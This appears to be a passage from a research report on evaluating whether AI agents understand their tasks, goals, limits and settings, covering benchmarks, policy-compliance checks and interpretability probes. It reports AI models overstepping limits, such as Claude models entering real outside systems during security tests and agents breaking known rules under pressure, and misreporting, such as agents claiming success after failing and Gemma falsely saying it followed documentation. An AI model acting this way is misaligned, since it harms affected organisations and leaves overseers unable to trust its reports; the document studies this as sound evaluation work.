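| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

Judging has the highest rate but the fewest wrong answers. Readers need to know which column they are looking at, though neither is misleading.

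Giving one correct definition may be too little evidence of understanding, so the researchers also simulated a stricter test in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly. Passing this test made a model only modestly more likely to get ten further judgements right. The models in the study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their scores are not a guide to current models.

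### An automated lower bound

Writing and marking such questions by hand is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also automated the process. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. If it is right, it writes five new questions on the same concept and answers them. The same model then marks each answer in a separate query. It must also write slightly wrong answers, which it should mark as wrong, so that a model that approves everything doesn't get a perfect score.

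When the model marks an answer unexpectedly, for example by rejecting one that was meant to be right, either the answer or the mark is wrong. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer as incorrect. The method misses cases where the model gives a wrong answer and approves it, so the number of mistakes it finds is a minimum.

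The average rate was 0.62, again doubled to adjust for chance, so about 31% of the marks were unexpected. Only the undoubled figure is a lower bound on the share of cases that contain a mistake, because doubling it counts mistakes that nobody observed. Some of the mistakes may also be slips rather than misunderstandings, since someone can understand what a cousin is and still lose track of a generation in a family tree.

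A related test had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. o3-mini contradicted itself at a rate of 0.03 and GPT-4o at a rate of 0.64, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected by chance. But on the automated test, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with a rate of 0.66 against 0.46. The two tests evidently measure different things, even though both rely on a model grading its own answers.

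### Objections to the keystone argument

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use. This is true, and it weakens the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that no human would give such a combination of right and wrong answers, but not the finding that a model's correct definition is poor evidence that it can use the concept.

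The post also complains that nobody gave people the same questions. Its author doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, but the comparison matters, especially for the psychology questions. These used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts decided which posts showed a given bias, but careful readers could disagree about many of them. A third complaint is that the doubling inflates the results. The post halves all the rates to undo the doubling, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the post's figures of about 20% for producing and editing should be about 40%.

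Other research supports one part of the keystone argument, that human misunderstandings are few and regular, but casts doubt on another. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 grid puzzles to 220 people online and found that they often gave exactly the same wrong answer. In one puzzle, 54 people drew the correct grid at the first attempt, but more drew one of three wrong grids.

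But the argument also implies that models go wrong in ways people don't, and the evidence for that is mixed. LeGris and colleagues could reproduce about half of the wrong grids from both people and reasoning models by making small changes to the correct program. Both groups tended to oversimplify and to settle for rules that explained only some of the examples. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in a simple question about cause and effect led people and models to make similar mistakes. So people, like models, can answer one question correctly and get a close variant wrong. None of these experiments used definitions, so they don't show how often people can define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

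### Five uses of one rule

Concepts like the haiku appear throughout a model's training text, so a model that defines them well may mostly be recalling what it has read. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, apply the same idea to rules that a model has to work out, using the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has one program that generates new examples and another that applies the true rule, so a computer can check every answer.

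| Use | What the model must do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Correct output on the examples and about 300 further grids |
| Classification | Judge whether five new pairs of grids follow the rule | All five judgements right |
| Generation | Invent a new pair that follows the rule | The true rule turns the invented input into the invented output |
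| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | The repaired pair follows the rule and stays close to the original |
| Inversion | Find an input that leads to a given output | The true rule turns that input into the given output |

All five have equivalents in the lamp task. Inversion, for example, means working out the lamp's initial state from its final state and the number of presses.

Scores on different uses of a rule are not directly comparable, because a definition has to work on hundreds of grids and an inversion on only one. Test designers also have to choose how far a definition should extend. In one puzzle, every grid in the examples is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One existing grid generator keeps to that width, while another extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. PotARCin uses the narrower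 kind. On grids from the broader kind, the models' programs were right only about 3% of the time across all puzzles, probably because the examples didn't show that the rules should extend in that way.

The researchers tested five models twice on every puzzle, mostly at low reasoning effort. The last column of the table is explained below.

| Model | Standard puzzle | All five uses | All five, if independent |
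|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Success on the standard puzzle ranged from 63% to 89%, and success on all five uses from 21% to 58%. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on the standard puzzle but differed by 20 points on the five uses. Kimi came last on the standard puzzle but did about as well as Claude on the five uses and far better than MiniMax. The standard score is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these models for work that involves more than producing answers.

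The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training. On these, the models solved 17% to 64% of the standard puzzles and passed all five uses on only 1% to 8%. The new puzzles may be hard, since the only check with people was that at least one of a few team members could solve each one. Among these puzzles, wrong grids made by people were the best test items, because models accepted 47% to 71% of them, a higher share than for any kind of error generated by a program.

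### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Passing five tests is harder than passing one, even for a system that understands the rule and only makes occasional slips. Beger and colleagues therefore calculated how often each model would pass all five if its successes were independent, by multiplying its five success rates. For GPT-5.4 this gives

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.34.

The actual figure, 46.6%, is higher, so GPT-5.4's successes on the five uses tended to be on the same puzzles. If they had overlapped as much as possible, it would have passed all five uses on 73.6% of the puzzles, the rate for its weakest use. Much of the drop from 84% to 47% therefore comes from combining five imperfect scores. It does not show that the model only partly understood the rules of the puzzles it failed.

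Results for individual puzzles are also not very stable, because each run gives the model only one try at each use. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 of these puzzles were the same in both runs.

A fairer test of the method is whether five different uses reveal more failures than five tries at the same one. The researchers compared the two on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had initially passed everything. Five different uses revealed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five tries at a single use. The difference was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points). But without the generation task, where results varied most between tries, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. This suggests that testing different uses finds few failures that repeating one use would miss, at least on puzzles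 the model has already handled well. Testing different uses is more valuable for showing which use fails, which helps distinguish models that a single kind of score would rank equally.

### Does a wrong answer contradict the stated rule?

Because each definition is a program, Beger and colleagues could run it and check whether it agreed with the model's other answers. When the program was correct, it agreed with 99.1% of the other answers that were right but only 21.1% of those that were wrong. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly.

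The 21.1% can't support that conclusion, because a correct program's output always differs from a wrong answer. Even if a model made only one mistake in a thousand, its agreement with its own correct program on wrong answers would be zero. The figure is above zero only because a program counts as correct here if it works on the puzzle's own examples and test grid, and such a program can still differ from the true rule on other grids.

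What matters is how often a model that has written a correct program goes on to give a wrong answer. The study's published counts for the 400 public puzzles, added up over the five models, give these rates:

| Use | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that contradict the model's own program |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, per pair | 7.2% (1,061 of 14,730) | 6.8% |
| Generation | 16.0% (472 of 2,948) | 10.1% |
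| Inversion | 10.1% (299 of 2,948) | 4.9% |

Contradictions therefore occur in roughly 5% to 10% of answers. The rate varies a good deal between models. GPT-5.4 misjudged 2.8% of the pairs and MiniMax 16.6%. More than half of the wrong inversions, and over a third of the wrong generations, agreed with the model's own program. In those cases the model seems to have consistently applied a rule slightly different from the official one.

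### Inferring the rule again each time

A real contradiction between two answers can occur even when the model correctly applies the rule it inferred each time, because PotARCin tests each use in a fresh context. When the model judges a pair of grids, it is given only the original examples, not the program it wrote earlier, so it has to infer the rule again and may infer a different one. The unstable rule classes in the ConceptARC study suggest that this happens fairly often. The problem is smaller in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues, where the question names a concept the model learned in training.

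An evaluator can distinguish between the two explanations by giving three copies of the model different information. The first gets only the examples, as in PotARCin. The second also gets the program that the model wrote earlier, and the third gets a correct statement of the rule. None of them should have a tool that runs code, since it could apply the rule for them. If errors disappear in the second copy, the model could apply its rule but did not reliably infer the same rule each time. If they persist in the third, the model has trouble applying a rule even when it is given one. Saving the inferred rule in the agent's notes would help with the first problem. For the second, the agent would need a program to apply the rule or someone to check its work.

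## Checking that it knows the goal, the limits and the setting

An agent can know how every part of a task works and still do the wrong job. It can mistake the goal, ignore the limits or misjudge the setting. For example, it might think it is practising in a simulation when it is turning off a lamp that someone is reading by. It could make any of these mistakes and still answer every question about the lamp's state correctly.

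### Restating the request

To check that an agent knows the goal, an evaluator can ask a copy of it what the user wants and what must be true when the job is done, then compare the answer with a prepared list. If a customer wants to move to a later flight, the list might require that the airline has cancelled the old booking, made the new one and charged the difference to the right card. An agent that leaves the payment out of its answer will probably stop too early.

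Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service tasks by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs, and in 36% of those the agent reported success anyway. The rate was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom. Not all of these reports come from misunderstanding, because an agent can know the completion conditions and wrongly believe it has met them. If a copy of the agent can list every condition at the end of a failed run, the agent more likely made a mistake in tracking the state.

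### Noticing what is missing

An agent can notice that a request is missing information, even though it can't restate what it was never told. To test this, the evaluator removes one piece of information from a complete request and watches what the agent does. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses into three kinds: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of noticing. Stating an assumption also shows that the agent noticed the gap, but it helps only if the user reads it in time to prevent any damage.

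In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks by blurring or removing the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the limits. They ran five models on every version in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs, and scored every run against the complete original request. The table leaves out the version with blurred context.

| Information given | Finished the task | Kept the limits | Both |
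|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that aren't told the goal mostly fail to finish, which a user will notice. Agents that aren't told the limits finish as often as they do when told, but every finished run breaks a rule. We can infer little about their understanding from this, because they had no way of knowing the rules they were scored on. It would be fairer to measure whether they ask what the limits are.

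Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. Whenever an agent asked something, they replaced that run's result with the same system's average on the complete request. The success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the limits were missing. The 3.2% implies that agents asked questions in only about one in 25 of the runs with missing limits.

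*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software operations, suggests why. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests, varying how clearly they described the action, how precisely they identified the target and how much harm a mistake could do. They tested five combinations of model and harness, mostly with small models that are no longer current. When the request named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs in which it acted, compared with 9% for the vaguest targets. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but moving the same operation to a shared live system barely changed how often they acted (from 65.5% of runs to 64.0%). Ji and colleagues point out that a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while danger doesn't point to any particular missing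 fact. A missing limit may go unnoticed for the same reason.

The harness also affects how often a model asks clarifying questions. One model asked in 31.8% of runs in its developer's harness but 10.5% in another, possibly because the first made asking easier. An agent that always asks would get a perfect score on incomplete requests, so *CLEAT* (2026) also scores whether an agent refrains from asking when the request is complete. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much each question improves the result. Gemini 3 Pro asked in only 18% of its trials on one set of office tasks, but gained more per question there than any other model did on any of the benchmarks.

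### Judging whether the surroundings are real

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions left out a limit (which systems they could enter) and wrongly described the setting as a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

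In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases. Anthropic then thought the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, it revised this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

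The investigators' methods would work for any test of whether a model knows its setting. They first took the evidence that Claude Mythos 5 saw during its run and showed each piece in isolation to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as coming from real systems at only 1% of its steps. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies were asked directly and the original was not. But the original described what it saw as part of the simulation at 72% of its steps, so the lack of a question can't explain most of the gap.

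The investigators also stopped the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had settled on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure later fell to almost zero, although the evidence had not weakened. The answers also depended on the question's wording. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time normally and 27% of the time when the investigators promised to keep its answer private. An evaluator who asks about the setting should therefore use several wordings.

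Finally, the researchers edited the evidence and let the model continue. When they added stronger signs at one point in the run that the system was real, Mythos 5 said the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from following its original route. If the model had acted only because it thought it was in a simulation, doubting that should have held it back more often.

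Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified the setting but not the limits. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A simulated test can't distinguish a model that recognises a simulation from one that would call anything a simulation, so the evaluator also needs evidence from real systems. A copy of the model can judge that evidence without being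 able to act on the systems.

### Successes that break rules

Many agents work under written policies, so an evaluator can compare the record of a run with the policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, do this for simulated customer-service tasks at an airline and a retailer. Their "procedure-aware evaluation" makes four comparisons between the policy, what the agent observed, what it said and what it did:

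- What it told the customer about prices, dates and other data, against the records it had seen.
- What it said about the policy, against the policy itself.
- What it did, against the policy.
- What it claimed to have done, against what it did.

An agent fails the third comparison if it refunds a non-refundable ticket, and the fourth if it announces a refund without issuing it. Two more checks cover whether the agent followed the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every question.

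GPT-5 acts as judge, reading the whole record and giving each of the six checks a 1 or a 0. The results then pass through a gate:

*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × *I*₃ × *I*₄ × *I*₅ × *I*₆,

where *U* is 1 if the benchmark counts the run as a success and each *I* is the result of one check. A single zero disqualifies the run, however minor the fault. The table gives success rates before and after the gate, and the share of successes that the gate removed.

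| Model | Retail | Removed | Airline | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 48% → 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 40% → 9% | 78% |

Mistral scored higher than Kimi on retail tasks before the gate and lower after it. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four attempts without a violation.

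Cao and colleagues checked all 131 disqualified airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% of the disqualifications. That figure doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, and GPT-5 was also judging its own runs. Some agents were disqualified without breaking a rule. Actions against the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations in these runs, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the rest were false statements, and only some of those bear on whether the agent knew the limits. An agent that misquotes the policy may have misunderstood it, but inventing a flight detail isn't evidence of that.

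The share of successful runs that break a rule also depends on which rules count. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, found a violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores. But 449 of the 723 violations in all that model's runs were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), which checks a set of encoded rules, reports violations in only 1 of 152 successful airline runs in one sample and 10 of 189 in another. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that makes a forbidden change often fails the task anyway.

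Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) want checks like these to become standard. Their position paper, *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, argues that benchmarks should score how an agent worked as well as what it produced. They propose a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task, with more weight on the riskier steps. In a trial on 20 research tasks, one task was to find how many points the drivers older than 28 had scored in a certain Formula 1 race. GPT-4.1 got the right answer and met 11 of the 12 requirements. It missed the other by adding up the points without running code, and the heavy weight on that requirement lowered its score from 92 to 84. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 for its process but gave a wrong answer. The checklist can show that an agent missed a step, but not whether it knew the step was compulsory.

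### Misunderstanding and non-compliance

An agent that breaks a limit may not have understood it, or may have understood it and gone ahead. The evaluator can tell these apart by pairing a question with an action, as with state queries. One copy of the agent says which rule applies to the next action and whether the rule allows it, and another copy acts. This gives four possible results.

| Stated limit | Action | What the result supports | What to try next |
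|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Keeps it | Understanding and compliance, if breaking the limit would have helped | A task that the agent can't finish within the limit |
| Correct | Breaks it | Non-compliance, or failure to see that the rule covers this case | A question about this exact action |
| Wrong | Keeps it | Very little: the agent may have had no reason to break the limit | A case where the stated limit and the real one differ |
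| Wrong | Breaks it | Misunderstanding | The same run with the correct limit supplied |

Opus 4.7 belongs in the last row, and its response to the added clues supports this. If an agent still breaks a limit after someone corrects its misunderstanding, the misunderstanding was not the only cause.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied the second row with 97 office scenarios in which the agent can't finish without breaking a rule, so the only way to comply is to stop and report. In one version the rule is in an internal document, and in another the user states it. Half the runs added pressure to persist, by telling the agent not to stop until the job was done and prompting it again if it stopped. Across 12 openly available models, agents broke 32.2% of document rules without the pressure and 43.6% with it. For user-stated rules, the rates were 4.7% and 8.5%.

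The agents seldom overlooked the document. Under pressure, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The sample contained only tasks on which the same model had followed the rule without the pressure, and in 88% of the compliant runs in the full sample, the agent cited the rule or the missing approval as its reason for stopping. This is good evidence that the models could apply these rules but did not comply. However, each model ran each task only once per condition, so some of the differences are due to chance.

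In one scenario, a research payment needed two signatures and had only one. The documentation allowed an exception only for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned. Gemma 4 12B noted this condition, used the exception anyway and reported that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the same rule, the model refused to make the payment, even when prompted six times to continue.

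The gap between the two versions may also reflect a subtler misunderstanding, in which the agent knows what a document says but treats it as advice that the user's request overrides. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule, which fits both this mistake and plain non-compliance. To help tell them apart, the evaluator can also ask who has the authority to waive the rule. If the agent answers "only the second signatory" and then pays without that person's approval, it is not confused about authority.

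An agent may read a rule and still fail to see that it applies. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that arrange care for patients. Agents read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs but still often acted without consent. In seven of the hardest scenarios, 52 runs achieved every required outcome, but all of them broke at least one rule. Each of these scenarios has one permission requirement that almost every agent missed. This pattern suggests that the agents did not recognise that they needed permission. Asking them at that point to name the rule that applies would test this.

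Showing an agent the rule doesn't always help. In *MetaAct* (2026), a program blocked forbidden actions, showed the agent the exact rule it had broken and gave it two more tries. In one simulated environment, most attempts still failed to correct the violation. This resembles the behavior of the file-lock agents that targeted files listed as locked, though some of the agents may have understood the rule and found no permitted way to continue.

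### When the instruction is still in view

A correct restatement is weak evidence of understanding if the agent can still see the instruction, because it can copy the words. Suppose an agent that understands a limit restates it correctly 99% of the time, and one that doesn't understand it does so 95% of the time. If an evaluator starts out thinking the agent is 50% likely to understand the limit, a correct restatement raises that to only 51%. Suppose the evaluator instead describes a new case and asks whether the limit allows it, and the agent that understands answers correctly 90% of the time, while the other does so 50% of the time. A correct answer then raises the probability from 50% to 64%, and correct answers on several independent cases would raise it much further.

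The new cases should come in pairs that differ in one relevant fact, such as a payment with one signature and the same payment with two. An agent that forbids everything will then get half the cases wrong. The cases should also avoid the instruction's wording, so that an agent can't pass just by matching words.

An agent may stop following a limit even when it understands the limit and still has it in context. Anthropic's investigators inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 run that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It could presumably have repeated the reminder word for word in every case. In an example from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at the ninth turn never to recommend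 anything over $50, and at the seventeenth turn it recommended headphones for $349.

In long jobs the instruction may also disappear, because many harnesses replace older parts of the history with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compares two runs of an agent that had to plan how to reverse a software release but not carry out the plan. The runs took the same steps until the limit disappeared from one of them, then diverged. An evaluator should ask about the limits again after each summary and just before any action that could break them. If the agent no longer knows a limit that the summary left out, the fault lies with the harness or whatever wrote the summary, and the agent may have understood the limit when it could see it.

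## Looking for the task state inside the model

An agent's answers, actions and written reasoning can all be misleading about the information it is using. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can look for the task's state there.

### Activations and probes

A language model turns each token, or piece of its input, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers, partly by using those at earlier positions, and the model computes its output from the last layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls these numbers activations and compares them to neural activity, which is also hard to decode. Balogh and Jelasity's chess models had 12 layers with 768 numbers per position, so a history of 100 tokens produces more than 900,000 numbers, none of which comes with a label such as "the lamp is on".

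A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a chosen fact from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,  *p*(on) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If *z* is 2, the probability that the lamp is on is 0.88. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the language model unchanged. The procedure has five steps:

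1. Run the model on many histories and save the activations at one layer and one point in the text, such as the last token before the agent acts.
2. Replay each history through the task's rules to get the true state, and use it as the label.
3. Train the probe on some of the histories.
4. Test it on other histories. Two moments in one history have a lot in common, so a history should never be split between training and testing.
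5. Compare the result with what a probe could achieve if the model did not track the state.

The last step needs several baselines. One is a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about the task, but its activations still depend on its input, so a probe can often extract some information from them.

Probes can also be compared with a classifier that sees only the text. In the file-lock study, Mouseli and Moayedi trained one on the words in the prompt, weighted by how distinctive they were. Its accuracy, averaged equally over locked and unlocked files, was 77%, compared with 79% for probes on Qwen3-8B's activations. The probes were also least reliable when the lock state had to be tracked through changes. Their AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.97 when the last lock value in the text was current, but between 0.47 and 0.69 when an odd number of flips had made it wrong.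 Much of the probes' success therefore probably came from lock values stated in the prompt.

A third baseline checks whether the probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict the labels, which a probe can do only by memorising which word has which label. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task its selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scores 90% on the control, its selectivity is only 5 points, and the 95% is weak evidence that the language model represents the property being probed. When they tested probes for parts of speech, a small neural network did about as well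 as a linear probe on the real task but much better on the arbitrary labels.

To adapt this to an agent's task, the evaluator has to attach the labels to something that recurs in new histories. For example, the evaluator could label every history that ends with a check of beta.log "red" and every history that ends with a move of alpha.log "blue".

### From reading to use

A successful probe supports only the weakest of three claims that people often run together.

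| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Readable: the activations contain the state | A probe finds the state in new histories and clearly beats the baselines |
| Used: the state affects what the model does | Changing the state in the activations changes the action, and a random change of the same size does not |
| Used correctly: the state affects behaviour as the task's rule requires | The change alters the actions that depend on the state, leaves others alone, and combines properly with later events |

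A model does not necessarily use a state that can be read from it, as in the earlier example of a bit that flips at every press without affecting behaviour. Real networks may carry such information for another purpose. A model might keep the number of presses because it helps predict the wording of the next log entry. Since that number also determines whether the lamp is on, the lamp's state would be readable even if the model never used it. The shortest-path taxi model's position was also readable, but the model performed poorly after a single detour.

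### The Othello experiments

The best-known attempt to establish all three claims uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing disks on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's disks between the new disk and another of the player's own, and the trapped disks change colour. A game record lists only the squares played, so the colours on the board, like the lamp's state, have to be worked out from the earlier moves.

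In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the previous moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. They then trained probes to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares for a model trained on randomly generated games, and on 26.2% for an untrained model.

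To test whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe showed a different disk there. They then let the model continue and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce. The model could not have memorised games that led to those boards, so this result is some evidence that it used the board as the rules require.

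The extra layer in the probe was a weakness, because a more powerful probe might compute the board from other information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed this objection by using linear probes. These read the board almost perfectly when trained to classify each disk as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Adding a single direction to the model's activations also changed its moves, about as effectively as Li and colleagues' more complicated edits.

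A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disk belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and 0 if White is. The disk is black exactly when *m* = *t*. A linear probe that reads *m* and *t* computes a score

*s*(*m*, *t*) = *am* + *bt* + *c*,

which has to be positive for black disks and negative for white ones. But *s*(0, 0) + *s*(1, 1) and *s*(0, 1) + *s*(1, 0) both equal *a* + *b* + 2*c*. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues asked about colour, while the model kept track of ownership. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost the state, since the model may represent it in terms the evaluator didn't think of.

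*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 LessWrong post, found that the model works out the state of the board using many separate rules tied to particular squares. For example, if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, but wrong if D4 is empty. The model seems to combine many such rules, whose errors mostly cancel out, whereas a person would apply one general rule about trapped lines. Balogh and Jelasity cite the post as showing that OthelloGPT's world model is fragmented.

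People disagree about whether such a patchwork counts as a world model. The finding is compatible with the editing experiments, because a model can work out the board by clumsy means and still use the result to choose a move. But it weakens the case that the model has learned the rule of Othello, and it suggests looking for failures on boards where several local rules go wrong together. The behavioural tests described earlier found few failures in an Othello model trained on random games, but they sampled ordinary continuations and didn't search for such boards.

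### A different result in chess

It is less clear whether chess models use the board that a probe can read. Another of Balogh and Jelasity's adversaries chose legal moves that made a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model relied on the board that the probe read, confusing the probe should have led the model into illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this adversary led the model into an illegal move from 54% of positions, compared with 67% for the random opponent.

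They also checked the illegal moves that this adversary provoked. For the models trained on the three largest collections of games, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. Training a model and its probe together, in the hope that a more readable board would produce better moves, made almost no difference.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board representation their probe reads plays no causal role in most of their models. Their evidence is strong for the last layer, but that is the only layer they probed, and by then a model has nearly finished choosing its move. A model could use the board in its middle layers and leave a copy in the last layer that affects nothing. The Othello edits changed earlier layers, so the two sets of results may be compatible. Editing the chess models' middle layers would help show whether they use the board there.

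### Replacing activations

The Othello study used a probe to decide what to change in the model's activations. An evaluator can do without a probe by copying activations from another history, as in the file-lock study. This method is called activation patching. If the model's choice of action depends on activations that represent whether a file is locked, copying them from a history in which the file starts locked into the matching unlocked history should make the model less likely to move the file.

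Mouseli and Moayedi measure the effect as

*R* = (*x*ₚ − *x*ᵤ) / (*x*ₗ − *x*ᵤ),

where *x* is some output of the model, such as the log-probability of the command to move the file, and the subscripts stand for the patched, unlocked and locked runs. Suppose *x* is −1 in the unlocked run, −5 in the locked run and −4 in the patched run. Then *R* is 0.75, so the replacement produced three-quarters of the difference between the two histories.

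A high value shows that the model uses the information, but not that it does so correctly. Mouseli and Moayedi examined 53 pairs of histories in which the file's lock had flipped once but Qwen3-8B without reasoning answered and acted as if it hadn't. Replacing activations at the words after the starting value produced 81% of the difference in the action. The activations contained a lock value and the model acted on it, but the value was out of date. To show correct use, the evaluator has to include histories in which the state has changed and predict which way each action should go.

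The prediction should also cover later events. After editing a model's activations to change the lamp from off to on, the evaluator can tell the model about one more press. A model that uses the state correctly should then act as if the lamp were off.

### How edits can mislead

Editing a model's activations can create a connection that the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) describe this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Two activations are enough to reproduce it. Suppose the first is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, but no later part of the network uses it. The second controls the action but is always 0 in practice. The activations are therefore (1, 0) when the lamp is on and (0, 0) when it is off.

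Suppose an evaluator chooses to edit a single direction, the diagonal, which gives both numbers equal weight. The two histories differ along this direction, and copying that difference from the "on" history into the "off" history gives (0.5, 0.5). The change in the second number changes the action, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the diagonal carries the lamp's state to the action. The edit has moved the difference from a number that the network ignores into one that normally never varies. Replacing the whole list of activations avoids this mistake because it leaves the second number at 0, but it also copies everything else that differs between the two histories.

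Edits can also fail even when the model uses the state. If a network keeps two copies of a fact, changing one may have no effect. A model that reasons before acting may reread the original text and restore the old value. The best direction for reading a fact may also differ from the best direction for changing it, which may be why editing the count that Dai and Fan's probe had read left the answer unchanged.

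A large enough edit to a network will change almost any behaviour. Random edits of the same size show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. It also helps to check that the edited model still writes sensible text and handles the rest of its task.

### Turning activations into text

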